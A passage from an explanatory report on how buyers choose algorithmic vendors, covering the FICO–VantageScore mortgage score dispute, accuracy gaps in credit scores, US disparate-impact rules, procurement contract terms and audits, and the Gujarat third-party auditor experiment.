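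### The dispute over mortgage scores

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them to investors. For decades they required a score from a single model, Classic FICO. The three national credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, together created its main rival, VantageScore. They also collect the borrowing records that both vendors use to calculate their scores.

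A 2018 law required the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to open the market to other scores. FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) describes what followed. In 2022 the agency approved VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T and planned to make lenders submit both with every loan. In July 2025 it announced an interim policy that let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. A lender could then leave out the worse score, which the requirement to submit both would have prevented.

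FICO objected at once in its *Statement on FHFA’s Interim Lender Choice Policy, announced Tuesday July 15th*, warning of "adverse selection and gaming". It said mortgage lenders that keep no risk would favour a less rigorous score and leave taxpayers exposed. It also said lenders overwhelmingly choose FICO for car loans, credit cards and other lending where they keep the risk. This is consistent with buyers caring about accuracy when they bear the losses, although habit and lock-in could explain it too.

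Glowacki and colleagues tested the warning on past loans for which both scores were available. They assumed that a lender would always submit the higher one, and calculated the share of borrowers in each score band who fell at least 90 days behind:

| Score band | Classic FICO | VantageScore | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
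| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 760–779 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Within a band, defaults were about 30 percent higher when lenders could choose which score to use. As in the Oak and Pine example, this is because a borrower with one high and one low score is riskier than a borrower with two high scores, but picking the higher score puts both in the same band.

A borrower's two scores often differ by more than the averages suggest. In these data, Classic FICO averaged 755, VantageScore averaged 765, and the higher of each borrower's two scores averaged 775. The lower must then have averaged 745, so the two scores were about 30 points apart on average. Using the higher score would have moved 60 percent of borrowers with Classic FICO scores between 680 and 699 up at least one band.

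Glowacki and colleagues acknowledge that the data begin after the 2008 financial crisis and include only people whom lenders had approved using Classic FICO. The estimate is also something of an upper limit, because it assumes that lenders always submit the higher score, and a lender may not obtain both scores for everyone.

In *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026), VantageScore's chief data scientist replies that a borrower does not become more likely to default because another model gives a different score. The chief data scientist adds that choice lowers costs and widens access, and that FICO had used its monopoly to raise mortgage score prices by more than 1,000 percent.

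The point about risk is correct, but it doesn't rebut the Milliman analysis. The same 3.3 percent of loans defaulted whichever score was used to sort them, but the score affects the price. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge an upfront fee that falls as the score rises, so a higher score leaves them less money to cover the same risk. Glowacki and colleagues quote an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the companies' guarantee fees would fall by 10 to 13 percent. Choice could raise the risk itself only by letting in borrowers who would otherwise have been refused, some of whom would repay.

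### How lenders have chosen so far

FHFA began a trial of VantageScore 4.0 with 50 lenders in May 2026 and opened the score to all approved lenders in September. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that lenders at first had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before calculating the fee. On October 1, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped the deduction and applied the same set of fees to VantageScore and FICO.

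VantageScore's share of newly securitised mortgages (loans packaged for sale to investors) then rose from 5 percent in September to more than 20 percent in October, according to company figures reported in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. The jump may be smaller than it looks, because Bolivar gives a share of more than 9 percent during the trial, which is hard to reconcile with 5 percent in September. Adoption was also uneven. On one day in August, more than 30 percent of the loans that United Wholesale Mortgage (UWM) and Rocket each sent to the two companies used VantageScore, while other lenders lagged (Finkelstein (2026), *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*).

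This is the clearest case of selection in the markets examined here. Buyers moved from one vendor to another within months, although neither vendor had changed its model. Their reasons are less clear. September's opening to all lenders, October's better fees and FICO's prices all encouraged the switch. But a UWM executive quoted in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026) described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, and said the difference saved people thousands of dollars. This suggests that at least one large lender valued the new score partly because it was higher.

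Not everyone gains. A loan originator told the same outlet that people with long credit records, herself included, tend to score lower on VantageScore. Rocket has made VantageScore its preferred model for loans it sells directly to consumers, and says that those who saved money saved $1,600 on average, a figure that leaves out anyone who saved nothing or would have done better with FICO.

With a single set of fees, a vendor could also attract lenders by adding points to everyone's score without changing how it ranks borrowers, much as rating agencies gained business by inflating bond ratings. There is no evidence that either vendor has done this, and FHFA's approval of specific models makes it harder.

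Lenders will soon have a third score to choose from, FICO 10T. FHFA plans the first loans using it for December 2027 and general use by September 2028, though these dates may change. If the scores' errors were independent and equally large, picking the highest of three scores would bring an average gain 50 percent greater than picking the higher of two. But the two FICO models probably share many errors, and FHFA expects to retire Classic FICO eventually. Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana (2026), in *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk*, examine both possibilities and warn that, without other changes, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to charge higher fees to bring in the same revenue.

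### Who pays, and who is speaking

If a score is too strict, reliable borrowers go without a loan and the lender loses their business. If it is too lenient, some borrowers take on debts they can't repay and may lose their homes. A lender that has sold the loan usually loses little. According to the mortgage newsletter Chrisman Commentary (2026), the credit risk falls on mortgage insurers, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the investors who take over part of it from them. Taxpayers may have to step in if losses are large enough. Higher fees would shift some of the cost to other borrowers, especially those whose two scores agree, who gain nothing from the lender's choice.

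Nearly everyone in the debate has a stake in it:

| Who | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| FICO | Lenders will pick the weaker score | Sells Classic FICO and FICO 10T |
| VantageScore | Competition cuts costs and widens access | Sells the rival score for its owners, the credit bureaus |
| UWM and Rocket | A second score saves borrowers money | Earn more when they make more loans |
| Glowacki and colleagues | Choice raises defaults within each band | Work for a firm that advises insurers and financial companies |
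| FHFA | Newer scores predict default better | Regulates the loan buyers; its director campaigns against FICO |

The Milliman paper names no sponsor, though FICO promotes another Milliman analysis that favours FICO 10T. The paper's figures deserve more weight than the vendors' statements because they are based on public data that others can check.

National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring* quotes documents showing that Freddie Mac had proposed approving FICO 10T and rejecting VantageScore 4.0. FHFA did its own analysis and approved both scores, which it says exceeded the required accuracy thresholds.

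### Scores that know less about some people

Choosing between vendors cannot fix a weakness they share. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit records for 50 million Americans with data on their homes, mortgages and incomes to test how well an earlier version of VantageScore had predicted default. One measure they used, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not. AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for those on low incomes.

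Blattner and Nelson included rejected applicants by checking whether they later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their service to local communities, because the extra borrowers approved then show how well people near the cut-off repay their loans. From this evidence, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

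A lender that knows a score is noisy will rely on it less and assume that the applicant is closer to average. If V is the variance of true creditworthiness and N that of the error, its best estimate is

average + V / (V + N) × (score − average).

Suppose V is 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. One applicant from each group scores 2 points above the average, which is the same for both groups. The lender estimates that the first applicant is 1.6 points above average and the second only 0.9. If it requires 1.2, it refuses the second applicant despite the identical score. Noise makes people who score below average look safer, so the overall effect depends on the cut-off. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise would remove up to half the gap in approval rates.

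Better software would not close the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight in training, but neither change narrowed it much. Differences in credit records, such as how many loans they covered, explained about half of the gap. People who cannot borrow also do not build the record they need to borrow later, which reinforces the problem. Adding new data such as rent payments, which FHFA says the newer models can use, might help more than switching vendors.

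More powerful models can widen the gaps in what borrowers pay. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues predicted defaults on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the use of machine learning, mainly because the new models could fit more complicated patterns, not because they could guess race from other data.

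Suppose, for example, that an old score puts 100 borrowers in one band with a 5 percent default rate. A better model separates them into 60 with a 3 percent risk and 40 with an 8 percent risk. The predictions improve and the total number of defaults stays the same. But the band's minority borrowers pay more on average than before if most of them are among the 40. Lenders that keep their loans would still want the better model.

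### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the lender about as well as its current model but produces smaller gaps between groups. If most people with thin files belonged to a minority group, Pine would be such an alternative to Oak.

These alternatives often exist because equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people. Developers who choose different variables or handle missing data differently can end up with models that perform almost equally but disagree about people near the cut-off. For example, default rates for FICO and VantageScore were similar in every band from 640 to 759, but the two scores often put the same person in different bands. The Milliman analysis did not compare racial groups, so it can't show which score has smaller racial gaps.

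Accuracy limits what a search can find. The more accurate a model is, the less an equally accurate one can differ from it in its decisions, and a perfect model would have no alternative. Blattner and Nelson found that new models hardly reduced the gap in accuracy, but a lender might still find one that reduces the gap in approvals.

Lenders that choose on accuracy and price have little reason to search. Suppose Oak costs $1 less per application than Pine, so choosing Oak saves the lender $1,000 on the 1,000 applicants, but Oak refuses 40 more people with thin files. The lender would choose Pine only if each of those refusals cost it more than $25. They cost it nothing, because it lends to equally profitable borrowers instead, though a legal risk could change that.

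### US rules on disparate impact

For decades, that legal risk came mainly from disparate impact, which NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines as liability for practices that look neutral but adversely affect people in a legally protected group. A lender could defend a practice by showing that its business needed it, but a challenger could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. Lenders therefore had a reason to find one first.

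The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has abandoned this approach. In a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, it declared that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau had never taken that position in the law's nearly 50 years, and it adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Its examiners had already stopped looking for disparate impact and now look for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026)). In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

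When a lender chooses a score for its price and the score does not use race, there will rarely be evidence of intent to discriminate. Federal regulators have therefore removed most of their own pressure on lenders to prefer a score like Pine.

Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On October 29 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed the second suit to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that that law allows disparate-impact claims.

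New Jersey has adopted its own rule on disparate impact, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. The objection has some force if a lender sets different cut-offs for different groups, but less if the lender picks one of two equally accurate scores and applies it to everyone in the same way.

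## Contract terms that could counter the pressure

A contract can put pressure on vendors where the law puts little. A buyer decides how to score the bids, what to pay for, what it may inspect and what the vendor owes if people are harmed. These terms can protect patients, applicants and borrowers, but a buyer that profits from refusals has little reason to ask for most of them.

### Scoring bids on harm

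The simplest remedy for selection is to change the figure that decides the sale. In the earlier calculation, savings S consisted of waste removed (W) and needed care refused (H), and picking the best of six vendors on savings raised H by $4.05 per member per month. Suppose that independent clinicians re-examine a sample of each bidder's past decisions to estimate H, and that the insurer scores each bid as

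S − w × H,

where w is the weight on refused needed care. With the same standard deviations as before (3 for W and 4 for H) and no correlation, the winner of six differs from the average vendor as follows:

| Weight w | Waste removed | Needed care refused | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.28 | +4.05 | +6.34 |
| 0.5 | +3.16 | +2.81 | +5.97 |
| 1 | +3.80 | 0 | +3.80 |
| 2 | +2.28 | −4.05 | −1.77 |

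As the weight rises from 0 to 1, patients gain and the insurer gets a vendor that is better at finding waste, but the insurer's savings fall. An insurer with 100,000 members would save about $3 million less a year at a weight of 1 than at 0.

Random errors in the estimate of H do little harm to patients. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4, a weight of 1 still leaves needed care unchanged on average, although the gain in waste removed drops to $2.28. A systematic undercount does more harm. If the insurer counts only refusals that are reversed on appeal, and appeals expose one wrongful refusal in five, a nominal weight of 1 is effectively 0.2. Multiplying the count by five would correct this, but it would also reward a vendor for refusing care less often to the patients most likely to appeal.

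Federal agencies already have to do part of this. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It requires agencies to test bidders' systems, as far as practicable, before choosing one. OMB also suggests criteria for comparing bids, such as open interfaces, thorough documentation and transparent prices, which protect the agency's budget and its freedom to switch vendors. None of them measures errors that harm the people whose cases the system decides, though an agency is free to add one that does.

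### Paying the reviewer

Most US states pay private health plans to run Medicaid, and a federal rule limits how those plans may pay reviewers. The rule, 42 CFR 438.210(e), appears in *Coverage and authorization of services* on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It requires every contract between a state and a plan to provide that reviewers' compensation "is not structured so as to provide incentives" to deny, limit or discontinue medically necessary services. The rule covers "individuals or entities", so it applies to outside companies as well as staff. Law Insider's *Utilization Management Incentives Clause Samples* includes a contract clause that repeats the rule almost word for word.

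In traditional Medicare, where the Medicaid rule does not apply, CMS pays WISeR vendors a share of the spending they avert. Because the vendors apply Medicare's coverage criteria themselves, they can profit from refusing care that meets the criteria, even if CMS says it pays only for refusing care that does not. Such a contract seems unlikely to satisfy the Medicaid rule.

The rule has weak points. A bonus for low total spending does not specifically reward denials, but every denial makes it easier to earn. Community Care's *Prohibiting Financial Incentives for Utilization Management*, a health plan's public statement, says that reviewers "are not specifically rewarded" for denials. That wording alone would allow such a bonus, but the statement also says that decision makers at every level get no financial incentives, which rules the bonus out. Federal law is looser about doctors' pay. A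 related rule in the eCFR bans specific payments to induce doctors to limit a patient's necessary care, but permits pay based on the use or cost of services if the plan meets conditions such as disclosure and protection against large losses.

More importantly, a rule about how vendors are paid does not control whether their contracts are renewed. EviCore had to show savings to keep its clients even when they paid a flat rate. The Medicaid rule can weaken a vendor's incentive to tighten its reviews during a contract, but the plan can still choose the bidder with the strictest reviews for the next one.

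Under a flat fee, the vendor also earns the same for careless work as for careful work. If software can approve a request but only a clinician can refuse it, approval is the cheapest option for the vendor, so wasteful requests get approved.

Penalties for reversed decisions could correct a savings share, if they are large enough. Let x be what the vendor earns from a refusal that stands and r the chance that someone reverses a wrongful one. Wrongful refusals stop paying when the penalty reaches

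x × (1 − r) / r.

With the $242.50 payment from the WISeR example and a reversal rate of one in five, the penalty has to be $970 on top of returning the payment, rising to $2,182.50 if the rate is one in ten.

Under a flat fee, the same penalty would be too harsh. The vendor gains nothing from refusing, and if appeals mistakenly reverse 5 percent of correct refusals, each correct refusal costs it $48.50 on average, so it would do better to approve any doubtful request. A balanced contract would also need to penalise the vendor for approving useless treatments, which only a check of approved requests can find. OMB's advice on incentive pay supports this, since agencies must consider whether a metric is "correctly tied" to the outcome they want.

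### Why a vendor stops at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, work out how audits, portability, incident reports and liability might change a vendor's behaviour. Their model has one vendor and one buyer, who act in turn:

1. The vendor chooses how easy its system is to check, t, and how much effort to put into reducing harm, e.
2. The buyer adopts the system if t meets a fixed purchasing requirement. It then chooses how closely to monitor the system, m. By now it is locked in, and s measures the cost of switching.
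3. Harm occurs with probability 0.6 − e in the worked example. Evidence of it emerges with probability 1 − exp(−t − m), and the vendor then faces a penalty.

The buyer monitors because evidence helps it recover part of its own loss. Lock-in shrinks the share it can recover to 1/(1 + s), which is half when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. A buyer that cannot credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence, so it monitors less.

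The vendor foresees this. Making the system easier to check than the buyer requires would cost money, win no extra business and make penalties more likely, so the vendor keeps t at the required minimum of 0.2. It reduces harm only until further effort would cost more than the penalties it avoids. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor satisfies the visible requirement but does less about harm than would be best for society.

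In the example, the two sides settle where

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ

m = (0.6 − e) / (1 + s) × exp(−0.2 − m).

Δ is the extra exposure to penalties that independent audits create. If the first equation gives more than 0.6, the vendor stops at 0.6, since no harm is left to prevent.

| Setting | s | Δ | Buyer's monitoring | Vendor's effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
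| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The last row overstates how useful portability is. An audit of that strength brings harm to zero at any level of lock-in, and the equations show that a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough. With portability alone, expected harm would be about 0.21 even if switching were free.

The zero also depends on generous assumptions. A Δ of 1 adds as much exposure as an audit that catches every harm. The penalty equals the full social cost of the harm, and the vendor can prevent all the harm for less than the harm costs society. Burnat and Davidson present the numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

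For health insurance, the most important assumption is that the buyer suffers from the harm. If the buyer's loss is set to zero, the buyer stops monitoring and expected harm is about 0.42 regardless of lock-in, so portability does not reduce it. Independent audits still reduce harm because they do not rely on the buyer.

The vendor's income in the model also does not depend on how much harm it causes. Suppose instead that a savings share paid the vendor 0.2 for every unit of harm, and the buyer lost nothing. The payment would outweigh the vendor's reason to make any effort, and harm would rise to its maximum of 0.6. The audit exposure needed to eliminate harm would rise from 0.42 to 0.62, with the increase needed just to offset the payment.

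With a single vendor, the model can describe adaptation but not selection.

### Rights to test and to obtain data

OMB requires federal contracts to let the agency evaluate a system regularly, for example every quarter. The test data should resemble real cases as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to them, because a vendor that has seen them can tune its system to pass. An agency may let the vendor run the tests if the agency supervises closely and gets results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

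To trace the cause of a rise in refusals, a buyer of review software would need stored requests, every past version of the software and a dated record of thresholds, as well as the right to run tests. If the contract does not require the vendor to keep this material, an audit may come too late to be useful.

A newer clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's central purchasing, took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause lets the government test a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and suspend use at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It also overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

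But it covers only products with language models, so a statistical tool like nH Predict would probably fall outside it. It also exempts contractors that use the model only in their internal systems, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. A company that sold an agency finished decisions instead of software might claim this exemption.

Public data can fill some gaps, but only if they are detailed. Since 2026 the Medicaid rule has also required plans to publish the percentage of requests they deny, as a single figure covering all services except drugs. A figure like that would have hidden the rise in UnitedHealthcare's nursing-facility denials.

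### Portability

Portability terms make it easier to leave a vendor. OMB's list includes moving data and models in usable form, passing knowledge to a successor, and securing rights to code produced under the contract. The first draft of GSA's clause also required open, standard data formats, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

Buyers have their own reasons to want these terms, which makes them the easiest to obtain. But the terms make it easier to leave a gentle vendor as well as a harsh one. Cedar saves an insurer $120,000 a year more than Ash on 1,000 requests. If switching from Ash to Cedar costs $200,000, the insurer needs 20 months to recover that. If portability cuts the cost to $50,000, it needs only five months and may well switch. The model leaves out this possibility because it has no rival vendor, although Burnat and Davidson expect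 portability to help most where the buyer is heavily exposed to harm. By that reasoning, portability should do more good for a lender that keeps its loans than for an insurer that keeps its savings.

### Notice of changes and incidents

Requiring vendors to report changes would address the unannounced ones that former EviCore employees described. Under GSA's clause, a contractor has seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

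The word "material" is open to dispute. An insurer could instead require notice before any update or new threshold that would refuse, say, 5 percent more of a fixed set of stored requests. OMB encourages agencies to go further and require vendors to meet a performance standard before they install a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one fails. Such terms work against adaptation only if the buyer objects to what it learns, and an insurer may be pleased that its vendor's system refuses more requests.

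Reports to a regulator avoid this problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to health, to the authorities. But wrongful refusals are hard to identify as serious incidents, because each one looks to the vendor like an ordinary decision, the damage may appear months later, and doctors may disagree about the cause. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the benefit of reporting depends on the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on. If patients appealed 18 percent of wrongful refusals, as they do for denials of nursing-facility care, and vendors reported only those, the regulator would learn of 23 of Cedar's 130.

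### Liability for outcomes

Liability for outcomes makes the vendor pay when its system causes harm, whether or not an audit has found anything. In the model, this raises the vendor's effort even if the vendor keeps its system hard to check.

Charging vendors for wrongful refusals can also change which vendor the buyer chooses. If Ash, Birch and Cedar each had to pay $1,000 for every wrongful refusal and added the cost to their fees, the insurer would pick Birch instead of Cedar, just as it would if it bore that cost itself. The insurer would not need to care about patients to make this choice, because the fees would reflect the harm.

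Real liability is much weaker, because someone has to prove the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, covers software and does not require proof of fault, but as Burnat and Davidson point out, a claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive also mainly covers injury and property damage, which does not help someone who lost a job or a loan. In October 2025, the EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

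A contract can shift a buyer's liability to the vendor, but it cannot create a claim for a patient who has none. In the United States, patients in employers' health plans can usually recover no more than the price of the refused treatment, and the *Mobley* case has not yet resolved when a hiring vendor is liable. A contract may also shift liability to a company that cannot pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets would lose no more from a $20 million judgment than from a $2 million one. Requiring it to carry insurance would help, and the premium might give some indication of how risky the insurer thinks its system is.

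### Why a buyer would ask

The main objection to such terms is that the buyers who most need them are the least likely to want them. An insurer that keeps the savings from wrongful refusals would be paying to reduce its own income. If it acted alone, it would also have to charge higher premiums than its rivals.

The objection is strongest against harm scoring, penalties for wrongful refusals and liability to patients. It is weaker against portability, notice of changes and access to data, because these terms protect the buyer from its vendor. Its strength also depends on the buyer. Lenders that keep their loans want accurate scores, and an employer might welcome a cheap test of whether a filter rejects good applicants. Public agencies may have a legal duty to consider the people they serve, though they also have limited budgets.

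If the buyer has no such reason, someone else has to impose the terms. The Medicaid rule is a good model because the state pays the plan and sets what the plan's arrangements with reviewers must contain. The federal government could do the same with Medicare Advantage, and large employers could do it with the insurers that run their health plans. A rule that binds every insurer also removes the disadvantage of being the only one to follow it.

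Existing laws mostly do not stop an insurer from choosing a vendor for its savings. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make decisions on medical necessity and required insurers to let regulators inspect their AI tools. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part. These laws prevent software from refusing care by itself, but EviCore's algorithm could increase refusals without doing that. Federal law also generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

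The insurance commissioners' work on vendors has narrowed. In a December 2025 draft, NAIC (2025) proposed that vendors "must register" before insurers could use their models in ways that directly affect consumers. Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that the responsible group was considering industry comments that might narrow the requirements. The July draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), makes the registry voluntary. Its first phase covers only pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as policies for homes and cars, and so excludes decisions on health coverage.

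The July draft contains two useful ideas. Regulators could bar insurers from using a model if its vendor withheld information, so the vendor would lose sales by keeping secrets. Insurers would also have to maintain contracts that give both them and regulators access to information about the model. If that second requirement applied to health coverage, it would secure data rights that an insurer might never request.

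In Europe, public buyers can use the European Commission's model contract clauses, which come in a full version for high-risk AI systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses cover matters such as risk management, documentation and audits. However, they are voluntary and leave the buyer and vendor to agree on payment and liability, so they do not change the vendor's strongest incentives.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's binding duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in private health insurance, but does not clearly cover decisions on individual treatments. Many providers may also assess their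 own compliance. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, self-assessment makes a system easier to check only as far as the provider chooses, and adds little independent exposure.

### What the terms cost

Vendors pass on the cost of audits, insurance and record-keeping. If compliance costs $200,000 a year, it adds 20 cents per request for a vendor that handles a million requests and $10 for one that handles 20,000. Common standards and shared test sets would reduce this gap. Lighter duties for small vendors would also reduce it, but a small vendor can be as harsh as a large one.

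GSA's first draft, in March 2026, met substantial opposition from sellers. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June revision that protected trade secrets, capped liability for the cost of removing a system and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause. The contractors' association PSC (2026) still asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased introduction. The final clause limits liability for removal costs to 25 percent of the order's value, though it also strengthened the government's right to suspend a model. GSA had to compromise even though it is one of the world's largest buyers, so a smaller buyer such as a regional insurer will get weaker terms.

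If buyers choose on savings alone, losing small vendors may not harm patients, because fewer bidders means less selection for harshness. If buyers instead deduct the needed care a vendor refuses from its savings, at full weight, the best of thirty vendors removes $6.13 more waste per member per month than the average one, compared with $3.80 for the best of six. Competition is then worth protecting, because compliance costs that drive out small vendors reduce the savings available to buyers.

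Stricter terms can also lead to more useless treatment, because a vendor penalised for wrongful refusals will approve more borderline requests. In every 1,000 requests, 110 more patients get treatment they need with Ash than with Cedar, and ten more get treatment they do not need. Most people would accept that trade-off. It would be harder to defend for a procedure that is usually useless and sometimes dangerous, so the penalty for a wrongful refusal should depend on the treatment.

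## Audits and disclosure: who checks the vendor

An insurer can stop favouring harsh vendors by counting the needed care they refuse against their savings, but someone must first estimate how much needed care they refuse. Vendors know their own systems best but have the least reason to report bad news. An outside auditor may be little more reliable if the vendor chooses and pays it.

### How accurate an audit has to be

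Suppose again that an insurer chooses among six vendors after subtracting the needed care each one refuses (H) from its savings, at full weight. The standard deviations are still $3 for waste removed (W) and $4 for H, but the estimate of H now comes from an auditor. If it contains a random error with a standard deviation of σ, the insurer in effect ranks the vendors on W minus that error. The winner then removes more waste than the average vendor by

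9 / √(9 + σ²) × 1.267.

| Audit of H | Waste removed by the winner | Needed care refused by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.28 | +4.05 |
| Perfect | +3.80 | 0 |
| Random error of 4 | +2.28 | 0 |
| Random error of 8 | +1.33 | 0 |
| Finds only half of H, random error of 4 | +2.12 | +1.88 |
| Reports the same figure for every vendor | +2.28 | +4.05 |

Random error does not make the winner harsher, because it is as likely to overrate a gentle vendor as a harsh one. It makes the choice more random. Even when the error is twice as large as the real differences in H, patients do no worse on average than if the insurer had chosen a vendor at random, though the insurer loses much of the benefit of comparing vendors.

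An undercount is worse because the wrongful refusals an auditor misses still count as savings. Quadrupling the sample would halve the random error but not fix the undercount, because an auditor who overlooks half of the wrongful refusals will do so in a sample of any size.

Doubling the estimate would correct the undercount, but it would also double the random error from 4 to 8 and reduce the gain in waste removed to $1.33. Doubling works only if the auditor misses the same share for every vendor. An auditor who missed a larger share for the harshest vendors would still help them win.

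### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant hires and pays. Among other safeguards, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical plant cost about $800, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

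Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and placed about half, at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
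- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

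Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules and found that the audits there were very unreliable. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors put 73 percent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19 percent. This is close to the last row of the table, in which every vendor gets the same reassuring figure, so the audit has no effect.

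Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80 percent but did not end them, as auditors still reported too many plants as just below the limit for particles.

Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. So the new rules improved reporting by changing how auditors behaved, rather than by selecting more honest ones. This is encouraging for AI audits because a regulator may not need to find unusually principled auditors if it can change how auditors are hired and paid.

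The plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports mattered to the plants that expected a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

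A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The study also tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but that effect may have depended on assigning auditors at random. An auditor who depends on clients for work gains from a reputation for leniency, with or without a bonus. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, and warn that back-checkers might begin colluding with auditors over a longer period.

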